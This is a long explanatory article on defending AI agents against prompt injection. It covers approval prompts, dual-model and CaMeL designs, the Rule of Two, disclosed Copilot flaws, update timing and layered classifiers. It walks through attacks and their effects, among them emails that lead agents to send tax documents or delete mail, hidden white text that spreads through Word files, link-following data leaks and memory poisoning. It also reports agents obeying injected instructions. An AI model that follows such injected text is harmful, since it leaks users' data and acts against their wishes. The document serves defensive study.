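In the email example, the user asked for a summary but sees a prompt to approve sending tax documents to a stranger. Refusing is the obvious answer if the user reads the prompt. The software should fill in the recipient and attachments directly from the proposed tool call, because a hijacked model might describe the action as "send summary to accountant".

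Willison predicted in 2023 that users would get tired of approval requests and learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts, and says that people stop paying close attention over time. The 93% figure alone does not prove this, since careful users would also accept nearly every prompt if nearly every action were harmless. More direct evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

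Users find it hard to keep reading approval prompts carefully when attacks are rare. If a user sees 50 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the first dangerous prompt will arrive after about 200 days on average. Fixed controls can reduce the number of prompts, for example by allowing mail to established contacts and asking only about new addresses. Even then, approval works poorly when the malicious action resembles the requested one. A user who told the assistant to deal with the accountant's requests will expect a prompt about tax documents and may not notice one wrong letter in the address.

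### Two models, only one of which reads the mail

Under the controls described so far, the model still chooses among the permitted actions after reading the attacker's text. Other designs prevent that text from influencing the choice.

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model can call tools but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads outside content but can't call any tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

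1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. If the email contains the compliance notice, the quarantined model may obey it, but it has no tool for finding or sending documents. The design guarantees that outside text can't add a tool call, but an attacker could still manipulate the summary to persuade the user to do something harmful.

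The guarantee holds only if the user's own request contains no injections and the controller never passes raw text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Text that the user pastes in from elsewhere could break the first condition. Willison did not measure how well the pattern worked. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

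It also has a gap, because an injection can change a value that the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the accountant a document, using the address in her last email. The privileged model correctly plans to send one document to one address, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the email. An injection in that email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

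### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes this gap by tracking data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values depend on which others. For the accountant's document, the program fetches her last email, has the quarantined model extract the address, fetches the document and sends it to that address.

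Each value carries labels called capabilities. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, these record the value's sources and who may read it. Suppose the program calculates a value *v* from *x* and *y*. If *S* stands for a value's sources and *R* for its permitted readers, the labels combine, in simplified form, as

*S*(*v*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*) and *R*(*v*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

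*v* inherits the sources of both *x* and *y*, and only people who may read both may read *v*. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, an ordinary function that allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow the assistant to send document *d* to recipient *r* only if *r* belongs to *R*(*d*). The attacker's address fails this test however the injection was worded. The software can then block the message or ask the user.

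*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine the set of possible action sequences. Outside data may influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. Protection against altered values also depends on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

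A policy also sees only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an open incident ticket to be closed before the agent finishes, which no check on a single call can express naturally. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of all its possible paths and checks rules on that map before any tool runs. One such rule, slightly simplified, is

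AG(send message → recipient trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the software shows it to the privileged model, which revises the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

#### What the tests of CaMeL found

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in *AgentDojo* while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests confirm that it is secure but report a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) also found a very low attack success rate, but in many of the cases where the attack failed, the agent had not finished the user's task either. Of 5,581 such cases, 4,706 contained at most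 two tool calls. Both papers present competing designs, and *MetaPermit* tested CaMeL with one model and without tuning, so their results may underestimate a well-configured version.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They divided the tools in *AgentDojo* among several cooperating agents and protected each agent with CaMeL but set no security policies. The table gives the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded.

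| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models lose less but also seem to gain less protection, since GPT-5.5's attack success rate in this test was already zero without CaMeL. The test used fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker might do better. CaMeL's advantage for a strong model is that its guarantee does not depend on which attacks the testers tried.

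The low rates also depend on the kind of attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that one group of attacks succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on the model MiMo-v2.5 when CaMeL's policies were switched off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also used no policies, yet their attack success rates stayed below 1%, probably because their attacks mostly tried to add actions, which the fixed plan prevents, rather than change the values in planned actions.

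#### Tasks that a plan cannot contain

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its privileged model has to write code to process a tool's result before the result exists. An ordinary agent can inspect a calendar entry before choosing how to parse it. The privileged model needs an exact description of the format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added one for every tool.

Other tasks don't fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks in which the outside data specifies the steps, such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks". The planner can't plan these steps because it can't see the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a case in which the user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a file. With policies off, the privileged model wrote an unsafe plan, a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. The interpreter followed the plan correctly,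 which gave the attacker the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold.

#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when agents cooperate. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an injection, which the coordinator and the database agent treated as data. But the coordinator then placed the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

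The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent a trusted instruction and a separate set of variables that the agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attacks succeeded against this version, but its completion rate on professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than individual CaMeL's.

### Allowing numbers and choices, but no free text

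CaMeL's planner can't reason about what an email contains. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* relaxes this restriction by letting the quarantined model send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but not free text.

In the paper's calendar assistant, the quarantined model reads an email thread and returns a list of proposed times, such as "Friday 15:00". The privileged model compares them with the user's calendar and decides whether to reply or book the meeting. If a malicious correspondent writes "send me your whole calendar", the privileged model never receives that request because it is not a time slot.

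The guarantee assumes that an attacker can't hide an instruction in the permitted values. A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so the developers limit the length of lists. Very large integers could also encode text, which is a reason to restrict their range. An attacker can still supply a false but valid value, such as a wrong meeting time, and the paper explicitly excludes misinformation from its guarantee.

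The researchers built three such agents and compared them with ordinary versions.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Attack success here means the share of shopping requests, email threads or bug reports in which the attacker achieved their goal. The shopping figure includes only requests for which the agent found the right product when there was no attack.

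The differences in task completion reflect how much of the outside text the restricted values can replace. The shopping agent needs only two scores for each product review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A meeting time fits completely into a fixed list, but reducing a bug report to a category, file positions and line numbers loses the explanation of what went wrong. Finding a suitable set of values for the bug-fixing agent took considerable testing, and a general email assistant would need a different set for each kind of request.

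### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These designs require developers to rebuild the agent. A simpler approach is to check which capabilities it combines. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three that together let an attacker steal data, all of which the email assistant has: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

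Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule, and credits Willison's trifecta and a similar policy for Google's Chromium browser as inspiration. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

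The rule is broader than the trifecta because property C also includes changes such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with human approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's message never reaches it. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it sends messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Removing C preserves most of the assistant's usefulness, but relies on those recipient rules and approvals.

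Willison doubts that every pair is safe. In the discussion thread *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected that an agent with A and C can cause harm without any private data. For example, a hijacked assistant with no access to old mail could still send insults in the user's name. Meta could answer that an account able to do this is a sensitive system, so the assistant has property B as well. But the safety of the pair then depends on a broad reading of "sensitive", and a developer who thinks only of confidential data will miss the danger.

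A more practical objection is that people want agents with all three properties. An assistant that answers a new client's question has to read a stranger's message, look through private records and send a reply. Meta accepts this and suggests that developers either add supervision or change the agent's properties during the task. For example, an agent could research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. This would work for a private report but not for a reply to the client, which has to leave the company. Meta also concedes that requiring approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background.

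The rule is therefore most useful for finding the point where an agent needs a stronger control. For an agent that needs all three properties, CaMeL can replace approval of every action with restrictions on individual pieces of data. The assistant may read a stranger's message and send mail in the same session, provided that the policies permit that particular document to go to that particular recipient. The trade-off is that CaMeL's planner lacks flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs make a similar trade-off, gaining security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

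### What products use in late 2026

Restrictions on networks and permissions have reached ordinary products. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts, including free ones. It limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker, but does not prevent injections from affecting the answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode is meant for people at elevated risk and removes some functions. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

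Google announced in May 2026 that its agent Gemini Spark would run each task in a fresh virtual machine and keep the user's credentials away from the agent. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have by default used a model to check actions instead of asking the user to approve each one.

It is unclear whether any widely used assistant runs CaMeL. The results above come from research benchmarks, and the large differences in task completion suggest that a company would have to adapt the design carefully to its own tools.

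### When a fixed control needs an update

A fixed control remains just as effective when attackers change their wording. If they replace the compliance notice with a fake invitation, an assistant without permission to send mail still can't send the tax documents, and the developers do not have to collect examples, retrain a model or reset a threshold.

A new route around the control does require an update. Claude's web-fetch tool is an example. The tool can read web pages, so an injection could try to make Claude visit a web address containing private information. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had entered or the companion search tool had returned, so a hijacked model could not simply compose such an address.

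In July 2026, Willison described an exception that Ayush Paul had found. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's website could offer Claude a series of links and learn private information from which ones Claude opened. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and fixed it by preventing the tool from following links found in fetched pages.

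This update removed the route, whatever text an attacker might use, whereas a classifier trained to recognise Paul's web page would have left it open to the next attacker with a different page. Willison notes that vendors usually fix reported leaks this way, by closing the channel through which the data left. The narrower rule also inconveniences honest users, because Claude can no longer follow a useful link from one page to the next unless the user supplies the address or the search tool returns it.

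## How quickly each layer responds, and what delay costs

Anthropic's change to the web-fetch tool closed the leak that Paul had found, but it came too late for anyone whose data had already leaked. An attack's harm depends on how long it keeps working as well as how often it succeeds.

For the disguised compliance notice, the exposure window opens when an attacker first uses it and closes when a working fix protects users. In between, somebody has to

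- discover that the attack exists,
- diagnose how it works and which layers it got past,
- build a fix,
- test it, and
- release it.

The length of the window, *T*, is the sum of the times these stages take, minus any overlap. For example, a company can block the address that sent a malicious email while its analysts are still working out why the attack worked.

A tool that speeds up one stage may not speed up the others. Gavish reports that Google's workflow for turning catalogued attacks into variants has increased synthetic data generation by 75%. The variants help engineers build and test a fix, but engineers can generate them only after someone has found the original attack.

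If the developer finds and fixes an attack before anyone uses it, there is no window of exposure. OpenAI is trying to do this with the automated attacker that prompted its December 2025 update to Atlas.

### The layers compared

Google gives the clearest account of which changes are fastest. A central policy engine holds the settings for user confirmation, web addresses and permitted sequences of tool calls. Engineers can change those settings to make what Gavish calls "point fixes". He says this is faster than refreshing a model, but not how long either takes.

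Published durations are rare. The table's only documented figure is Cisco's, for releasing a detection model. The other delays are estimates based on the work each change requires. All of them start after diagnosis.

| Layer | Who can make the change | What needs retesting | Typical delay | How far the fix generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Whoever runs the detector | The pattern, on stored traffic | Hours to two days (estimate) | Little beyond the reported wording |
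| Classifier | Whoever trains the detector | New and old attacks, harmless traffic, the threshold | Several days to weeks for release alone (documented by Swanda and colleagues) | Often to close variants, less reliably to new methods |
| Model training | The model's developer | Everything the model does, including ordinary tasks | Weeks to months (estimate) | Possibly to new methods, if the training attacks vary enough |
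| Fixed control: new setting | The company that runs the agent, sometimes its customer | Tasks that use the restricted action | Hours to days (estimate) | To any wording, if the attack needs the blocked action |
| Fixed control: redesign | The product's developers | Every task that the new design affects | Weeks to months (estimate) | As above, for more kinds of action |

Defences that can be updated quickly usually stop only a narrow range of attacks, but a new setting in a fixed control can be both quick to apply and broad in effect. For example, a setting could stop the assistant from sending attachments to new addresses. Because honest users also lose this function, a company may prefer to use such a block only until it has a better fix.

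*PI-Hunter* (2026), which describes an automated search for injections, uses temporary patches of this kind. A language model chooses among measures such as listing the malicious instruction in the agent's system prompt, restricting the vulnerable interface or isolating the compromised source. The patches stop the search from finding the same injection again and push it towards other routes. A real attacker who encounters such a patch can also try other routes.

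Classifiers need updates even when no single attack stands out. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and tested it on the following nine months. The detector's performance declined as jailbreaks changed. The paper suggests retraining regularly, such as weekly or monthly. A fixed schedule adds delay, because an attack that arrives at a random time comes, on average, half an interval before the next retraining. That is 3.5 days on a weekly schedule and about 15 days on a monthly one.

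### What a day of delay costs

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a day. A share *p*₀ of them succeed before the fix and a share *p*₁ after it. If the fix arrives after *T* days, the expected number of successful attacks over *H* days is

*N* × [*p*₀ × *T* + *p*₁ × (*H* − *T*)].

Each day of delay therefore costs *N* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) additional successful attacks.

In an invented case, attackers send 1,000 compliance notices a day to users of the email assistant, and 10% succeed. The company can update its classifier after 2 days, which leaves a success rate of 3%. It can also retrain the model, which takes 60 days but leaves a rate of only 1%. Over 90 days, the expected totals are

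- classifier update: 1,000 × (0.10 × 2 + 0.03 × 88) = 2,840, and
- retraining: 1,000 × (0.10 × 60 + 0.01 × 30) = 6,300.

Without any fix, the total would be 9,000. Retraining leaves the lower success rate, but more than twice as many attacks succeed, because 6,000 of them happen before the new model is ready. After that, retraining catches up by only 20 attacks a day. The two totals are equal when

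0.14 + 0.03*H* = 5.40 + 0.01*H*,

which gives *H* = 263. Retraining is the better choice only if the attacks continue for longer than about 263 days.

The company can do both. If it updates the classifier on day 2 and releases the retrained model on day 60, the expected total over 90 days is 200 + 1,740 + 300 = 2,240. This assumes a 1% success rate after day 60, which ignores any further attacks the classifier might stop. The classifier update limits the damage until the retrained model is released, which then lowers the success rate that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Swanda and colleagues recommend the same sequence for detectors, with basic protection first and better-trained models later.

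Two days is optimistic for a trained classifier, given Cisco's release times. A 14-day delay would raise the classifier's total to 3,680, still far below the 6,300 for retraining.

The assumption that the success rate stays at 3% matters more. Suppose attackers find a new wording 14 days after the update and the rate returns to 10%. If the company does nothing further, the total over 90 days is 8,020, only slightly better than having no fix. If it instead responds to each new wording within two days, and each update works for 14 days, the total is 3,540.

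### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, show how much each kind of fix can achieve. They show less about speed, because Anthropic has not published how long each change took.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced the browser extension to 1,000 users. The company had tested it on 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios, with the agent acting autonomously. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email in the name of the user's employer contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in hidden form fields, the mitigations reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

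Many of these early mitigations were quick to change. Anthropic had already rewritten the system prompt and blocked categories of high-risk websites, such as financial services, when it was just beginning to build and test more advanced classifiers.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a different test, in which an adaptive attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the success rate of the attacks that the model encountered. The old safeguards are the ones the extension launched with.

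| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate on Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0% without any change to the model. Without safeguards, moving from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 cut it only to 8.0%, and moving to Sonnet 4.5 made no difference. For a user who already had the old safeguards, the new safeguards cut the rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, while the new model cut it only to 7.6%.

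In this test, changing the layer around the model reduced successful attacks more than changing the model did, whereas in the hypothetical case retraining led to the lower attack success rate. The new safeguards removed 80% to 86% of the successful attacks on each of the four models, so their effect hardly depended on the model.

Several things limit the comparison. The safeguards combine classifiers with an intervention that guides the model after a classifier flags something. Anthropic improved both, so the figures can't show how much better the detection became. The change from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 also can't be attributed entirely to training against injections. Each figure rests on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which is enough to establish the large differences but not the one between 2.0% and 1.4%. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the attacks and ran the tests.

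#### The same safeguards against stronger attacks

Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, shows that the November safeguards carried over poorly to new attacks. Anthropic had retired its original test because no attack still succeeded against its newest models, even without safeguards, and had replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

On the new test, 17.6% of attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards reduced successful attacks by about one twentieth, compared with more than four fifths in the old test of the same model.

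Without any safeguards, Opus 5 did much better, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding. This comparison favours the newer model, because Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and improve its safeguards. Opus 5 may therefore have been trained on attacks that the old safeguards had never encountered. With updated detectors and a classifier that checks each action, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

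The two tests used different reasoning settings and judged success differently, so their absolute rates are not comparable. But both compared Opus 4.5 with and without safeguards, and the differences in method alone do not easily explain why the safeguards' benefit went from large to small. The most plausible explanation is that the safeguards were fitted to the attacks of 2025. This supports the formula's implication that *p*₁ will not stay low unless somebody keeps updating the defence.

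### How long disclosed flaws stayed open

The best public evidence of complete response times comes from security researchers' reports that include dates. The cases here all concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants, so they are weak evidence of whether Microsoft responds faster or slower than its competitors.

#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to steal internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a specially written email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft that month and published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* dates the fix on Microsoft's servers to May, between 90 and 150 days after the report, depending on the exact dates.

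Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Several months is a long time to fix a critical flaw in a service that Microsoft runs itself. The public accounts don't break that time down into diagnosis, building and testing, so it is unclear which stage took longest.

#### The self-copying injection in Word

iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes an injection that spreads through documents, found by the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy. An attacker hides instructions in a Word file as small white text on a white background. Copilot for Word removes the formatting before it reads the file, so the model receives the hidden text like any other text. If a user drafts a new report from the file, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the report, which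 can then infect other documents. In Måløy's demonstration, the injection also halved the financial figures in the report. Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage.

| Date in 2026 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| Early April | About 30 | Microsoft releases a new editing function, and the original wording stops working |
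| Later | Not given | Måløy gets past the change with a new wording, and Microsoft opens a second case within a day of his report |
| 14 July | 130 | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | 131 | Måløy has broken the new version with the help of GPT-5.6 |
| Late July | 144 | Måløy publishes the attack without the exact prompts |

Måløy had extended the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. CyberInsider (2026) notes that Microsoft's changes blocked the original prompts, but Måløy said at publication that no comprehensive mitigation existed for this class of attack. Users were therefore exposed to the original prompts for about a month, and were still exposed to the wider class of attack after 144 days.

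The model upgrade was slow, as expected from the table of layers, and it did not provide the broad protection that might have justified the wait. But one successful attack is not enough to estimate a success rate. GPT-5.5 may have resisted many wordings that worked on its predecessor, and Måløy is a more persistent attacker than most.

He argues that a detector in front of the model would only move the problem to the detector, because it would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects. This is a reason to doubt that another classifier could solve the whole problem, but it doesn't apply to every control. For example, before software removes the formatting, it could discard text that no reader can see. The attacker would then have to write the instructions in visible text, where a user might notice them.

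The formula also underestimates the harm from delay when an attack copies itself, because *N* grows during the wait. If the number of infected documents doubled every ten days, there would be eight times as many after 30 days as on the first day. Deleting the original file would not stop the spread. Måløy's attack was a demonstration, so there are no figures for how fast it would spread in a real company.

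#### Other Copilot flaws

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a chain of flaws in Copilot, including ways to leak data and plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory. The blogger reported them to Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft had patched them by the time he published the full account in 2026. The flaws share the identifier CVE-2026-24299 in the public register of vulnerabilities.

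Måløy disclosed another memory flaw in June 2026. A malicious web page could use Copilot's summary function to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across sessions until someone deleted it by hand. Releasing a fix for a flaw like this may not end the harm, because the fix can stop attackers from planting new memories but leave the old ones in place until someone finds and removes them.

### Why discovery probably takes longest

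The exposure window begins with the first real attack, which may come before the report to the vendor that starts the timeline in these cases. If criminals had used EchoLeak before January 2025, the window would have been longer than the disclosure timeline, and perhaps nobody would have known.

Discovery is probably the longest stage when attackers find a weakness before defenders do. No published average confirms this, and any average would be biased because it could include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

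Victims often notice nothing to report, because a hijacked assistant may still write a good summary. The classifier that let the compliance notice through also produced no alert to prompt a repair. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as tool-call logs, complaints or its own attempts to attack the product.

Random checks are a weak substitute. Suppose users give the assistant 10 million tasks a day, 100 of which end in a successful attack, and reviewers examine 1,000 of each day's tasks at random. They would come across a successful attack about once every 100 days, and they would still have to recognise it. Reviewing tasks with unusual tool calls first would be much more efficient, but only if the attack causes such calls.

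Microsoft found attacks that users had not noticed, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. It analysed patterns on the public web and signals from its security software, Defender, and found many attempts to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants. Companies had put the instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that the assistants would recommend their products in later conversations. Schneier (2026) quotes Microsoft's count of more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*. A user who later received a biased recommendation would have had little reason to connect it to a button on another website. The count includes only the prompts that Microsoft found, and does not measure how long they had been in use or how often they worked.

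Suppose that, in the invented case, discovery takes 30 days and the classifier update takes another two. Halving the update time would save one day and prevent 70 successful attacks, while halving the discovery time would save 15 days and prevent 1,050.

Human and automated searches may each find attacks that the other misses. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, while OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed.

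Outsiders also help find attacks. In October 2025, when Atlas was new, Fortune (2025) reported that social media users were already sharing successful injections, including one that used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns. Campaigns produce many similar events, which makes them easier to detect than a single attack, such as one carefully written email to one accountant.

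### When customers run the detector themselves

A vendor can protect every customer of a hosted service with one release. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft had fully mitigated EchoLeak on its side and that customers did not have to do anything. EchoLeak's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database has a dash in place of an affected version number, and customers had no version to check or replace.

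When customers run a detector on their own computers, a vendor's update doesn't protect them until they install it. Each customer first has to learn about the new version, test it on local traffic and choose a new threshold. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to migrate from the first Prompt Guard, but Meta can't migrate for them. Any developer who hasn't migrated still relies on a detector that, in Meta's test, caught only about a fifth of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

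Even diligent customers must wait for the vendor to release an update. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta* listed three models, all released in 2024 or 2025. If this catalogue is complete, the newest version was at least nine months old. The jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* declined over a period that long.

Attacks that a downloadable detector misses also take longer to discover. The operator of a hosted detector can examine an attack on one customer and use it to protect the others. The developer of a downloadable detector usually does not see the traffic, so it learns about missed attacks only if customers report them. Customers may accept this delay because they don't want to send private mail to another company.

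*SoK* (2026), a review of research on software vulnerabilities, advises operators to apply updates by default and measure how long deployment takes. This is sound advice for ordinary software, but a new detector version may start blocking a customer's harmless traffic. The customer could reduce this risk by installing each version immediately in shadow mode, as Cisco does, and activating it after a short comparison with the version in use.

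In the invented case, an average delay of 30 more days would raise the classifier's 90-day total from 2,840 successful attacks to 4,940. Self-hosting does have one advantage in speed, because a customer who notices an attack can write a local rule the same day without waiting for the vendor to confirm the report.

Even with a hosted product, the customer may have to act before a fix takes effect. Måløy also found that hidden instructions in external emails could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary or insert internal material into replies to the attacker. According to iTnews, Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has switched on an Exchange Online setting that marks mail from external senders. Until an administrator turns it on, the customer remains exposed despite the fix.

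## How to combine layers

Any layer may be out of date when a new attack arrives, so developers use several and rely on one to stop what another misses. The added protection depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose the email assistant has an injection classifier that misses 10% of attacks, a model that follows 5% of them, and an action check that lets through 20% of the resulting actions. An attack has to get past all three. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attacks that succeed is

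0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks are hard for every layer. They might imitate the accountant and ask for a document that the user could plausibly want to send. The classifier misses 90% of these attacks, the model follows 50%, and the action check lets through 90%. The averages are still 10%, 5% and 20%, so on the remaining attacks the layers miss only about 5.8%, 2.6% and 16.3%. The total is now

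0.05 × (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.90) + 0.95 × (0.058 × 0.026 × 0.163) ≈ 0.0205.

That is about 2%, twenty times higher than before. Nearly all the successful attacks are hard ones, and an attacker who sends only hard attacks will succeed 40.5% of the time.

Testing the three layers separately would give the same results in both cases. To get the right total, a developer has to measure each layer on the attacks that got past the previous ones. In the second case, the classifier misses 10% of all attacks, the model follows 24% of those, and the action check lets through 86% of the attacks the model follows. Multiplying these rates gives the correct total of 2%. The action check stops four fifths of attacks in general but only about one seventh of those that reach it.

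Developers are tempted to multiply the layers' average miss rates because measuring the joint rate takes many attacks. A few hundred attacks are enough for a fair estimate of a 10% miss rate, but supporting a joint rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes, by the same rule that applies to false positives.

### Different information, different reasons to fail

The example also shows that adding a layer helps much more if its failures are independent of those of the other layers. If the developers retrained the classifier until it caught every easy attack, its average miss rate would fall from 10% to 4.5%, but the total miss rate would only fall from 2.05% to 2.03%. Adding a fourth layer that tended to miss the same hard attacks, with a miss rate of 10% on average and 90% on the hard ones, would lower the total to 1.8%. A fourth layer that missed 20% of both easy and hard attacks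 would lower it to 0.4%, despite having twice the average miss rate.

Layers should use different information and fail for different reasons. Two text classifiers trained on the same public attack collections may both miss a wording that is not in those collections. If an action check reads the attacker's email, the text that manipulated the agent may also manipulate the check. By contrast, a rule that limits outgoing mail to known recipients fails when an attacker controls a known recipient's account, which does not depend on how the attack is worded.

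Variety has a price. If a system blocks an item whenever any layer flags it, and the layers have independent false positive rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃).

If three layers each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, and their errors were independent, together they would flag almost 3%. If they all wrongly flagged the same items, the total would be only 1%, but such similar layers would probably also miss the same attacks.

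### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code, follows the rule fairly closely. It replaces most approval prompts, which users had been accepting almost automatically. It became the default on most plans in August, and an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced its extension to most Claude apps.

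Auto mode has an injection classifier, which Anthropic calls a probe, and an action check. The probe scans whatever a tool returns, such as a file or a web page. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, auto mode passes it to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

The action check evaluates shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the tool results and the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored credentials to a web address "for validation". If the agent obeys, the check receives only the user's messages and a command that sends credentials to an outside address. It can block the command without information about why the agent proposed it.

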